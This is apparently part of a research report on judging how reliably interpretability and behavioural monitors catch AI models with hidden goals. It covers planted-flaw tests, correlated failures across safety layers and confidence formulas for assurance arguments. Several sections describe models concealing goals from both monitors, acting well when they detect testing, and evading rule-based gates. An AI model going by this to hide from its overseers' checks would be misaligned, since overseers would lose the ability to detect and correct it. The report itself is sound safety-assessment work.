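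All of these are rates per response, whereas the developer's 46% is a miss rate per model. Running a probe on many responses gives it more chances to catch a model that lies often, but also more chances to raise a false alarm on a harmless one. If each honest response had an independent 1% chance of raising a false alarm, 100 of them would raise at least one 63% of the time. The developer would have to choose how many alarms justify action and measure misses under that rule.

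The labels are also uncertain because, as Smith and colleagues point out, training a model to say false things changes its actions but may or may not change its beliefs. A model that gives wrong answers after a trigger phrase could be deceiving someone, or it could have acquired a reflex. If it is a reflex, missing it may not count against a deception detector, and finding it may be only weak evidence that the detector works. Cooney and colleagues tried to solve this by building 13 model organisms whose written reasoning reveals what they believe. They acknowledge that this is circular, because establishing that a model believes something other than what it says is already a form of lie detection. Such a test set can only contain lies that some method can expose, so lies that no method can expose never count as misses.

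### What a perfect score can support

Suppose the developer plants 30 independent flaws and the check finds all 30. If the true detection rate is *d*, the probability of this happening is *d*³⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives:

*d* = 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.905

The 95% lower bound on the detection rate is about 90.5%, because a perfect score would occur less than 5% of the time at any lower rate. The miss rate could still be 9.5%, so even with no false alarms, the result supports at most a roughly tenfold reduction in the odds of the hazard.

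| Planted flaws found, with no misses | 95% lower bound on detection | Largest reduction in odds this supports |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 4 times |
| 30 | 90% | 10 times |
| 100 | 97% | 34 times |
| 300 | 99% | 100 times |
| 3,000 | 99.9% | 1,000 times |

After *n* finds and no misses, the miss rate could be as high as about 3/*n*. A thousandfold reduction requires a miss rate of 0.1% or less, so showing it takes about 3,000 finds without a miss. In a small sample, one miss noticeably lowers the bound on the detection rate. With 29 finds out of 30, the lower bound is 85% and the reduction is less than sevenfold.

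The bound is deliberately cautious. Bayes' rule uses the average miss rate, and an assessor who began by treating every detection rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely would calculate an average miss rate of 1 in 32 after 30 finds, which would support a 32-fold reduction. The extra reduction comes from the assessor's starting assumption, and even with it, a thousandfold reduction would need about 1,000 finds.

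Independence is harder to achieve than the table suggests. Suppose the developer makes the 30 organisms with five training recipes, and the recipe alone determines whether the check works. The sample size is then effectively five, the lower bound falls to 55%, and the largest supported reduction is 2.2 times. Similarly, the 16 runs per model in *AuditBench* give a precise detection rate for that model but don't increase the sample of 14 behaviours.

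### Error seeding and the realism of planted flaws

Software engineers can estimate a detection rate by error seeding, a method usually credited to Harlan Mills of IBM in the early 1970s. They plant known bugs in a program and count how many the testers find. Suppose they plant 100 bugs, and the testers find 80 of them along with 40 natural ones. If planted and natural bugs are equally easy to find, the testers have found about 80% of the natural bugs too, so the program had about 50 natural bugs and about 10 remain.

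But if natural bugs are half as easy to find as planted ones, the 40 found are only 40% of the total, and 60 remain. The test results are the same either way. Engineers can only plant bugs they can think of, and these may well be simpler than those programmers make by accident. Error seeding at least turns up some natural bugs to compare with the planted ones, whereas researchers have found no naturally occurring hidden goals in AI models to use for such a comparison.

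*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives direct evidence that some planted flaws in AI models are unusually easy to find. It covers 33 model organisms, most of them trained on text about a single subject. The researchers compared each organism's activations with those of the original model on the first five tokens of random web text. The differences revealed the subject of the training even though the web text was unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, they pointed to words such as "cake". An AI agent given this information identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces. A naturally acquired goal might not leave such traces at all, since nobody would have trained the model on a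 narrow set of documents about it.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training more systematically. They planted three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food, in two small models using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models given the same quirk by different methods showed it about equally often. How easily interpretability tools could detect a quirk still depended heavily on the training method. Quirks were often harder to detect when they were added during a stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural flaw would arise.

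The bias can also run the other way. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 organisms from that collection and found that crude training had damaged some of them. The logit lens, which translates a network's internal activations into the words they make most likely, revealed the quirk better in organisms that had kept more of the original model's abilities (a correlation of 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge test). Testing this tool on a damaged organism could therefore overstate its miss rate.

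In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied a flaw that nobody had planted for research. They asked Chinese models 90 questions about politically sensitive subjects. The models often gave false answers but sometimes gave true ones, which suggests that the models had learned the facts. Probes trained on unrelated data about truthfulness detected the false answers about as accurately as the best method, which was to ask the censored model to classify its own answers. This suggests that probes can detect natural flaws, and that such flaws are not always harder to find than planted ones. But the researchers knew which subjects the models censored and what the true answers were, whereas someone looking for a hidden goal would not have comparable information.

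An assessor can't correct for this bias with a fixed discount, because its size and even its direction depend on the tool and the training. It is more defensible to test on model organisms made by many different methods and to give the most weight to results from those that seem most realistic.

### Why coverage remains a judgment

Tests on model organisms estimate sensitivity to the kinds of flaw that someone thought to plant, but coverage also depends on kinds that nobody planted. The developer's figure of 60% might come from an assessor who judges that a hidden goal, if the model has one, has a 60% chance of leaving a readable trace on the prompts the check uses, a 25% chance of leaving a trace only on other inputs, and a 15% chance of taking a form nobody has described. The developer could investigate the 25% by adding prompts and building organisms that respond to them, but no experiment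 on planted flaws can measure the 15%.

This limits the benefit of further testing. Finding 30 out of 30 would support a sensitivity of about 90%, the developer's figure. Finding 3,000 out of 3,000 would raise that to 99.9%, but with coverage still at 60%, the credit for a clean result would barely change. A developer who reports the 99.9% as the overall detection rate has assumed 100% coverage, perhaps without noticing.

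Some evidence does bear on coverage, however. Researchers can leave one kind of flaw out of a tool's development and then test the tool on it, as the probe studies did. Repeating this for many kinds shows how often the tool works on flaws its makers hadn't prepared for. Having an outside team choose the flaws is better still, since it may think of forms the makers overlooked. A developer can also record natural problems that users or other audits find and check whether the tool had flagged them. This sample leans towards problems that are easy to notice, but it doesn't rely on planted flaws.

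Good, building on an idea of Turing's, published an estimator for the chance that the next item sampled belongs to a kind not yet seen. The estimate is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of items in the sample. Using it for hazards requires a random sample of naturally occurring ones, and a set of planted flaws doesn't qualify because it contains only flaws that researchers thought of.

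Another candidate is the share of the variation in a model's activations that a feature dictionary leaves unexplained. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation from its features, and the result never matches exactly. If a dictionary leaves 20% unexplained, it doesn't follow that there is a 20% chance of missing a hidden goal, or that coverage is 80%.

The unexplained 20% doesn't support either conclusion, because it is an average over a set of texts, usually ordinary ones, while coverage is a probability over the forms a hidden goal might take. A goal could depend on a very small part of the activation that falls within the unexplained 20%, or the dictionary could reconstruct the goal perfectly as a combination of features that no reader recognises. The *AuditBench* agent missed the model that cheated on programming tests even though it could see the relevant features.

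Yoo and Skapars provide some evidence that the amount of variation an activation component explains is a poor guide to its importance. They broke activations down into components and looked for small sets that would let a probe recognise unfamiliar kinds of deception. Choosing the components that explained the most variation worked about as well as their best method on the easiest dataset but much worse on the other two. These components were not sparse autoencoder features, but the same problem could affect a dictionary of such features, because training it to reconstruct as much of the activation as possible favours large patterns, whether or not they relate to the hazard.

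The unexplained share is more useful for comparisons. If a dictionary built for last year's model leaves 20% unexplained in that model and 45% in the new one, the developer has a reason to doubt that the old test results still apply. If the share is much higher on certain inputs than on ordinary text, those inputs are worth examining more closely with another method. In both cases the assessor has grounds to lower the coverage estimate, but still has to decide by how much.

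## Multiplying failure rates across layers

Any realistic interpretability check will miss something, so developers add other layers of protection and hope that one will catch what another misses. Engineers call this defence in depth. Harm gets through only if every layer fails, so assessors often multiply the layers' failure rates to estimate how often that will happen. The estimate is correct if the layers fail independently, but it can be far too low if they don't.

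### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known model of defence in depth comes from the psychologist James Reason. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes a series of barriers between a hazard and the people it could hurt. Each barrier has unintended holes, like a slice of Swiss cheese. The holes open and close at random, and harm occurs when they line up.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual arithmetic for AI safeguards. If layer *i* misses an attack with probability *m*ᵢ, and the layers fail independently, the attack succeeds with probability:

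*m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₙ

The probability that every safety layer fails at once depends heavily on whether the failures are independent. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of the techniques add no protection. These probabilities differ by a factor of a billion, even though each technique has the same failure rate in both cases.

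Reason's model doesn't justify the multiplication, because it describes how accidents happen but has no rule for how often the holes line up. Even holes that open at random may not open independently, since one event, such as a budget cut, can open holes in several barriers at once. Reason's account of what causes the holes suggests that this will be common. According to *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*, Reason distinguished active failures, which are errors or violations by frontline workers, from latent failures, such as poor management decisions and flawed technological design. A poor management decision can easily weaken more than one barrier.

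The picture also suits accidents better than adversaries, because it emphasizes randomness over deliberate action. A model with a hidden goal might search for a way past all the barriers at once, and then whether the holes line up would depend little on chance.

### Nanda's case for interpretability as one layer

Some interpretability researchers now describe their own tools as one imperfect layer of defense among several. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, made this case in a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. Nanda had once hoped that researchers would fully reverse-engineer AI models, but no longer expects interpretability to show on its own that a model isn't deceptive. Nanda thinks that finding deceptive AI "mediumly reliably" would still be very helpful as part of a portfolio of methods.

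Going by Wiblin's introduction to the interview, "mediumly" might mean picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time. If those figures were coverage and sensitivity, the miss rate would be 19%, compared with 46% in the running example. But these include concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge, which may be far easier to find than a goal the model is hiding.

Nanda also made the argument in writing that year, in a post that Dung and Mai cite. Nanda argues there that an interpretability layer is worth having even if it misses many things, as long as it carries some signal and its errors are not too correlated with those of the other layers. But Nanda doubts that interpretability, behavioural methods or the two together will give high reliability for superintelligent systems without major breakthroughs, and suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping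 a catastrophe. The argument is a reason to add an interpretability layer, but it doesn't include an estimate of how often all the layers would fail together. An assessor who multiplies several mediocre miss rates until the product falls below 0.1% therefore can't cite Nanda in support.

### Joint miss rates in the running example

Suppose the developer runs both checks from the running example as monitors on released models, with the same miss rates. Out of 1,000 models that have a hidden dangerous goal, the interpretability monitor misses 460 and the behavioural monitor misses 300. Multiplying the miss rates gives 0.46 × 0.30 = 0.138, so 138 models get past both. On this calculation, adding the interpretability monitor cuts the number of undetected models from 300 to 138, a factor of 2.17. A clean result from the interpretability check was worth the same factor under Bayes' rule.

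But the figure of 138 doesn't follow from the two miss rates alone. The 460 and the 300 could be different models, in which case none would get past both monitors. Or all of the 300 could be among the 460, in which case 300 would get past both. The interpretability monitor would then add nothing, because it would catch only models that the behavioural monitor also catches. Without an assumption about dependence, the joint miss rate can be anything from 0% to 30%.

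A plausible case lies between independence and complete overlap. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 models with hidden goals conceal them well enough to get past both monitors. If each monitor's overall miss rate stays the same, these 200 are included in the 460 that the interpretability monitor misses and the 300 that the behavioural monitor misses. Of the other 800, the interpretability monitor misses 260 (32.5%) and the behavioural monitor misses 100 (12.5%). If those misses are independent, both monitors miss 0.325 × 0.125 × 800, or about 33. In total, about 233 models get past both monitors, a joint miss rate of 23%.

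If *c* is the share of hazards that defeat both layers, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the layers' overall miss rates, then:

joint miss rate = *c* + (*p*₁ − *c*)(*p*₂ − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

If the developer runs both checks before release and both come back clean, the same joint rates also determine how far doubt falls from the original 5%. A clean behavioural audit alone would reduce it to 1.6%.

| Assumption about overlap | Both miss | Interpretability miss rate on what the behavioural check missed | Doubt after two clean results |
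|---|---|---|---|
| No shared misses | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Independent misses | 13.8% | 46% | 0.7% |
| 20% of hazards defeat both | 23% | 78% | 1.2% |
| Complete overlap | 30% | 100% | 1.6% |

An assessor needs the number in the third column, because the interpretability check's added value depends on its miss rate among the hazards that the other check missed. The interpretability check's overall miss rate of 46% is the right figure only if the two checks miss hazards independently.

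Adding layers helps very little if the same concealment defeats them all. A third monitor with a 30% miss rate would lower the joint miss rate from 23% to 20.4%, while multiplication would give 4.1%. With ten monitors, multiplication would give less than 0.001%, but the true rate would still be 20%, the lowest that any number of such layers can reach. Adding a monitor that missed half of all hazards, including half of the concealed ones, to the original pair would help much more and could cut the joint rate to about 12%.

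*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026), which concerns defences against attempts to talk a model into misbehaving, writes the dependence as a correlation. For two layers that judge the same input, the relationship is exact:

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses, and multiplication is the special case where ρ is zero. A positive correlation reduces what the second layer adds, but the second layer still helps as long as it blocks anything the first lets through. So Nanda's condition is easy to satisfy if the question is only whether to add the layer, but estimating how much the layer adds is much harder.

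When two monitors have different miss rates, the correlation between their misses cannot reach 1. In the concealment example ρ is 0.41, and with miss rates of 46% and 30% it can be at most 0.71. At that maximum, the monitor with the higher miss rate catches nothing that the other misses, but someone told that the correlation was 0.7 might think it still contributed something.

### Separately written programs that failed together

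Developers often argue that two safeguards are independent because different teams built them by different methods. Software engineers tested a form of this argument in the 1980s when they studied N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system runs all the versions and adopts the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently.

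*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported on 27 programs that students at two American universities had written from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, and then ran all 27 on a million more.

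The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, ten times the roughly 126 that their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

Some pairs were far worse than that average. One program from Irvine failed 97 of the million tests, and one from Virginia failed 2,297. If their failures had been independent, we would expect 0.2 joint failures. The two programs failed together on 94 tests, so pairing them would have prevented almost none of the Irvine program's failures.

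The students hadn't copied from each other, but several had made the same natural mistakes. Some assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true at limited precision. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs.

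Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs, and said that N-version programming could still be useful. Critics questioned the use of students. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, adds that the launch problem may be close to a worst case, because its logic hides many internal errors until particular inputs expose them in several programs at once. Other experiments gave widely varying results. In a NASA experiment, a group of three programs failed on average only four times less often than a single program, while the average improvement in a later flight-control experiment was about 13 times. Bishop also measured pairs of faults in programs for a nuclear protection system and found correlations ranging from strongly positive to strongly negative. In some pairs, one program's error always produced a 1 and the other's a 0, so the two programs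 could never be wrong together.

AI-written programs appear to have the same problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a replication in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents using 23 models write 48 versions of the launch program. They also found substantial common failures.

### Variation in difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why this should happen even when the programmers work entirely separately. Let θ(*x*) be the proportion of all the programs that programmers might write for a task that would fail on input *x*. A high θ(*x*) means that *x* is a difficult input. Two programs chosen at random both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives:

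P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

(E[θ])² is the product of the two average failure rates. Var(θ), the variance of difficulty across inputs, is zero if every input that occurs is equally difficult, and positive otherwise. Multiplying the average rates therefore underestimates the probability that both layers fail whenever some of these inputs are harder than others.

The effect can be large even when failures are rare. Suppose programs fail 1% of the time on average. If every input is equally difficult, two programs fail together 0.01% of the time. If all the failures come from a tenth of the inputs, on which programs fail 10% of the time, the joint rate is 0.1 × 0.1², or 0.1%. This is ten times higher, even though the programs were developed separately and fail independently on any given input.

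Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, explains the same idea with two pumps in an emergency cooling system. If one pump fails to start, the conditions are probably harsh, so the other pump is more likely to fail too. For the monitors in the running example, *x* would be the form of the hidden goal. A miss by the behavioural monitor is evidence that the goal is hard to detect, so the interpretability monitor is more likely to miss it too.

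Eckhardt and Lee's model draws both programs from one population, so what is hard for one is hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended it to cases where a project deliberately uses different methods for each version. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and the variance becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

In the concealment example, the covariance is the difference between 23% and 13.8%, or about 9 percentage points. Covariance can also be negative, if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. Deliberately choosing diverse methods can therefore make joint failure less likely than it would be if the methods failed independently.

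Suppose that half of hidden goals show up often in behaviour but leave faint traces in the activations, and the other half show up rarely in behaviour but leave strong traces. The interpretability monitor misses 72% of the first group and 20% of the second, an average of 46%. The behavioural monitor misses 10% of the first group and 50% of the second, an average of 30%. If the monitors' misses are independent within each group, the joint miss rate is the average of 0.72 × 0.10 and 0.20 × 0.50, which is 8.6%. This is considerably lower than the 13.8% obtained by multiplying the two overall miss rates.

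A developer who wants this result should choose the second monitor for its performance on goals the first one misses, even if its overall miss rate is somewhat higher. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) distinguishes diversity in how people build software versions, in the versions themselves, and in how they fail. Probes and behavioural tests are different products, but only diversity in how they fail reduces the joint miss rate.

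### The beta factor

Neither difficulty function is usually known, so reliability engineers often summarise dependence in a single number. The beta factor, β, is the probability that when one component fails, the others have failed too because of a common cause. For two identical layers with miss rate *p*, a simple version of the method gives:

joint miss rate ≈ β*p* + (1 − β)²*p*²

The common-cause term, β*p*, soon dominates as the layers improve. If each layer misses 1% and β is 0.1, the joint rate is about 0.11%, compared with the 0.01% that multiplication would give. Nearly all of the 0.11% comes from common causes.

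Littlewood cites hardware data in which β ranges from 0.07 to 0.4, and gives an example of a system that needs at least two of its three components to work and may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. Each component could have a failure probability of 1.8% if failures were independent, but with realistic common causes that probability must be below about 0.5%.

If we apply the same range to the behavioural monitor's 30% miss rate, both monitors would miss between 2% and 12% of hazards for a common reason, and the joint miss rate would be between 14.6% and 19%. That is a more sensible default than 13.8%, but the values of β come from physical equipment, and there is no particular reason to expect AI monitors to fall in the same range. In the concealment example, a single β can't describe both monitors, because common causes account for two-thirds of the behavioural monitor's misses and 43%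 of the interpretability monitor's.

Littlewood also questions whether β stays constant as components improve. Engineers may be better at removing faults specific to one component than faults that all components share. Suppose the developer halves the behavioural monitor's misses among the 800 goals that aren't concealed. Its overall miss rate falls from 30% to 25%, but the share of its misses that comes from concealment rises from 67% to 80%. The joint rate falls only from 23% to 22%. An assessor who kept β fixed would credit the developer with reducing the concealed misses as well.

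### Whether AI safeguards fail together

One experiment shows both kinds of result in a single set of safeguards. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested gates that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. One gate was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in the action's text, and the others were language models that judged the action. The test included 560 actions that the gates should have blocked.

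| Pair of gates | Separate miss rates | Joint rate if independent | Actual joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Two judges both missed nearly five times as many actions as multiplying their miss rates predicted, while the rules and a judge missed actions almost independently. If a gate's referrals to a human count as misses, the median correlation was 0.43 between judges, about the same as in the concealment example, and 0.01 between the rules and a judge.

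Yang also found that a gate's own accuracy was a poor guide to what it added. An extra pack of rules reduced the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% on the stricter count, but it caught nothing that the original rules and any three of the judges had all missed. Similarly, a developer could spend a year improving an interpretability monitor's overall detection rate and gain nothing if the behavioural monitor already caught every newly detected hazard.

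No attacker adapted to the gates during Yang's test, and Yang warns that someone familiar with the rules could word a harmful action to get past all of them. The near-independence of the rules and the judges on those 560 actions therefore doesn't show how they would perform against a model trying to get past both.

Dung and Mai approach the question theoretically, by judging which of seven conditions might defeat each of seven techniques for making AI models safe. The three easiest techniques to use, which all train a model on feedback or on supervision from a weaker overseer, share almost all of their failure conditions. Representation engineering, which finds the internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty and then alters them, has a different set of failure conditions. For example, Dung and Mai think it could still work after a sudden jump in capabilities, and they take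 this as tentative support for including interpretability in defence in depth.

Representation engineering fails if a model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned, or if it generalises from its safety training in a dangerous way, for instance by learning to deceive more effectively. Both conditions also defeat the three easy techniques, and both could produce concealment of the kind in the running example. So the techniques may share few failure conditions, but the overlap may still be large when those conditions are weighted by how much they matter for hidden goals. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it covers training and design methods, not monitoring, so it can't provide a correlation between the developer's two monitors.

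### Causes the two monitors share

An assessor can at least list the possible causes of a miss and ask which would affect both monitors. The interpretability monitor may fail because a probe reads the wrong layer, a feature dictionary reconstructs the relevant activation badly, or a probe trained on short texts doesn't work on long ones. None of these causes should affect a monitor that reads only what the model writes and does.

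Other causes of failure mainly affect the behavioural monitor. Ordinary training rewards a model for outputs that people approve of, so a model may learn to sound harmless whatever its goals are. That training puts less direct pressure on its activations. A harmful act, such as a small change to a program that creates a security hole, may also look innocent unless its purpose is known. If the activations reveal the purpose, the interpretability monitor can catch an act that the behavioural monitor misses. This is the main reason to hope that the covariance is small or even negative.

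The shared causes are more worrying:

- Both monitors may have thresholds that the developer set using the same model organisms, so both are weak on any kind of goal those organisms didn't include.
- The same people may have written down what counts as dangerous, and forgotten the same cases.
- One language model may read both the interpretability tool's output and the transcripts. The two monitors then start to resemble two of Yang's judges.
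- A model may recognise when someone is testing it and behave well throughout. Wiblin suggested in the interview that this could undermine interpretability as well as reading a model's written reasoning.
- A model may have learned to hide from both. This becomes more likely if the developer trains it against the monitors, because training then rewards whatever gets past them.

The developer can address most of these causes. Separate teams can define the hazards and build the test models, different language models can read the two outputs, and the developer can avoid training against either monitor. Using different language models may help less than it seems to, since *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as their capabilities rise. Deliberate concealment is the hardest cause to remove, because it depends on the model and not on how the developer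 organises the work.

### Testing the layers together

The developer can measure the joint miss rate directly by running both monitors on the same planted flaws and counting how many both miss. This needs a reasonably large set of flaws. With 30, the expected number of joint misses is about 4 under independence and about 7 in the concealment example, a difference that could easily arise by chance. With 300, the expected numbers are 41 and 70, which the developer could tell apart.

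A large set doesn't help if it leaves out the hazards that cause the dependence. Suppose nobody knows how to build a model organism that hides its goal from both monitors, so the developer tests only the kinds of goal that make up the other 800. The interpretability monitor misses 32.5% of them, the behavioural monitor misses 12.5%, and both miss 4.1%, as expected if the monitors were independent. The monitors therefore appear independent, and the developer reports a joint miss rate of 4.1% when the true figure is 23%.

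Software reliability researchers haven't found a general correction either. *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) reports that research has found no simple way to set an upper limit on the correlation between two channels. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) argues that experiments can't justify assuming independence where the required reliability is extremely high. The same dependence problem arises between the claims of a structured argument. A tighter bound avoids assuming independence, but it requires a component that might be perfect.

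Without such a component, the miss rates alone imply only that two layers together miss no more than the better one does. In the running example that limit is 30%, and an assessor who uses it gives the interpretability monitor no credit. To claim any of the difference between 30% and 13.8%, the developer has to show that the interpretability monitor catches hazards that the behavioural monitor misses, and argue that hazards missed by both are rare.

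## Confidence formulas for structured arguments

How much two checks catch together depends on how their misses are related, as well as on their individual miss rates. In December 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby published a method that requires assessors to address this relationship at every step of an assurance argument. Assessors work upwards from the evidence, choosing a formula for each claim according to why its subclaims support it.

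### Carrying confidence upwards

The first number is the probability that a useful claim is true, given the measured claim beneath it. If the step has a sideclaim, the assessor also multiplies by confidence in the sideclaim, and can apply a further factor if the inference itself is uncertain. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, 80% confidence in a subclaim, 90% in the sideclaim and a factor of 0.95 for the inference give 68.4% confidence in the claim above.

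*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) treated all steps with several subclaims alike. Because an argument is logically sound only if every subclaim is true, it multiplied the confidences or, more cautiously, added up the doubts. Both methods give lower confidence as the argument grows. With twenty items of evidence at 95% confidence each, multiplication gives 36% for the top claim and adding the doubts gives zero, however the developer organises the argument. Deleting an item of evidence raises the confidence in the top claim. A note from August 2025 withdraws both formulas from general use.

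The newer method keeps the logical requirement but bases confidence on concerns, which are scenarios in which the parent claim is false. Each concern has a subjective probability. Every subclaim eliminates some concerns, and confidence in the parent claim is the share that the subclaims eliminate together. For example, testing might rule out some of the ways a program could contain unreachable code, and static analysis might rule out others. The total share eliminated depends on how much the two sets overlap.

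### What each formula assumes

The product of doubts is for subclaims that address the same concerns by different means. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident from testing that a program has no unreachable code, and 90% confident from static analysis. If static analysis eliminates the same share of the concerns left after testing as it does of all concerns, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, and confidence is 99.5%. The miss rates of independent layers are multiplied in the same way.

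The weighted partition applies when each subclaim covers a separate group of concerns, such as different hazards or operating conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a system with two hazards. The first alone accounts for 60% of the risk, the second alone for 30%, and everything else, including both together, for 10%. If confidence in the three groups is 90%, 95% and 80%, weighting each by its share of the risk gives a total of 90.5%. With equal weights, the result is a simple average.

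Containment applies when one subclaim eliminates only what another also eliminates. The first subclaim then adds nothing, so the combined confidence is the highest confidence in any single subclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for such arguments in themselves, but they recommend the formula as a conservative bound when nobody can justify assuming that the subclaims are independent.

A conditional chain combines subclaims that must all hold, each building on the one before. Barrett and colleagues' claim that a developer would withdraw a dangerous AI function within a week has this form, because detecting the danger is useless unless the later steps also work. The assessor multiplies together the confidence in each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. If the steps are independent, the assessor can simply multiply their individual confidences. The sum-of-doubts formula gives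 the lowest possible confidence for subclaims that must all hold, however they depend on one another.

Bloomfield and Rushby apply all of these to the same three subclaims, with confidences *c* of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 and doubts *d* of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2.

| Formula | Calculation | Assumption | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃) | All must hold, dependence unknown | 0.55 |
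| Product of confidences | *c*₁ × *c*₂ × *c*₃ | All must hold, independent | 0.612 |
| Conditional chain | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | All must hold, each given the earlier ones | 0.761 |
| Average | (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃) / 3 | Separate concerns, equal weights | 0.85 |
| Weighted partition | 0.5*c*₁ + 0.3*c*₂ + 0.2*c*₃ | Separate concerns, unequal weights | 0.865 |
| Containment | largest *c* | Complete overlap | 0.9 |
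| Product of doubts | 1 − *d*₁ × *d*₂ × *d*₃ | Same concerns, independent | 0.997 |

(The paper's printed working for the weighted partition swaps 0.8 and 0.85, which would give 0.86.)

The remaining doubt ranges from 45% to 0.3%, a factor of 150, although the evidence for each subclaim is equally good in every case. An assessor who reports only the final figure therefore omits the most important judgement, the choice of formula.

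### Bounds for unknown dependence

Sum of doubts and containment are both examples of Fréchet bounds, which limit the probability of a combination when nobody knows how its parts depend on each other. For two claims with confidences *a* and *b*:

max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(*a*, *b*)

max(*a*, *b*) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, *a* + *b*)

The developer's interpretability check eliminates 54% of concerns and the behavioural audit eliminates 70%. By the first line, their overlap is between 24% and 54% of concerns. By the second, together they eliminate between 70% and 100%, leaving a joint miss rate of 0% to 30%, the same range as before.

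Bloomfield and Rushby warn that assuming independence can cause larger errors when confidence in each subclaim is low. With two subclaims at 49%, the product-of-doubts formula gives 74%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%. With subclaims at 95% and 90%, the range is only 95% to 100%, but the doubt could still be as high as 5%, ten times the 0.5% that the formula gives. They advise assessors to try the alternatives and investigate further if the difference matters to the decision.

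### The formulas applied to the developer's checks

For the running example, confidence has to mean the share of concerns eliminated, so it is 54% for the interpretability check and 70% for the audit. These are not probabilities that the model is harmless. The last column of the table uses Bayes' rule to convert each result into the developer's remaining doubt, given an initial doubt of 5%.

| Formula | Share of concerns eliminated | Doubt after two clean results |
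|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 24% | 3.8% |
| Product of confidences | 38% | 3.2% |
| Containment | 70% | 1.6% |
| Weighted partition | 82% | 0.9% |
| Product of doubts | 86% | 0.7% |

The sum of doubts and the product of confidences don't fit this problem because they estimate the share of hazards that both tests would find, while the developer needs only one test to raise an alarm. Adding the audit to the interpretability check would lower the share of hazards eliminated from 54% to 24% under the sum of doubts, or to 38% under the product of confidences. Under containment, the interpretability check adds nothing, because the formula assumes that the audit would have found everything the check finds.

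The weighted partition fits an incomplete check best. Hazards divide naturally into those with a form the check can see and those without, and the weights are already available, since coverage is the share in the visible group. If the check deals with the visible forms and the audit deals with the rest, the calculation is:

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.82

Product of doubts gives 86% because it also counts the audit's chance of finding visible hazards that the check missed. Those hazards are 6% of the total, and finding 70% of them adds about 4 percentage points. The partition also gives 86% if the assessor uses both tests for the visible group.

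The partition is useful because it exposes an assumption. Both 82% and 86% depend on the audit finding 70% of the hazards that the check can't see, but 70% is the audit's average over all hazards. Suppose the audit can't detect half of the hazards that the check can't see, as could happen in the earlier example where a fifth of hazards defeated both monitors. The audit would then find only about 44% of the hazards that the check can't see, and the partition would give 71.5%, barely above the 70% from the audit alone. Someone using product of doubts could easily overlook this, because that formula has no separate entry for how well the audit finds those hazards.

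A partition also needs a complete list of groups. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applied Assurance 2.0, the approach that includes these formulas, to two AI cases. It found the routes to harm easier to list for a scheming coding agent than for a future superintelligence. The developer will almost certainly need a group for forms of hidden goals that nobody has described.

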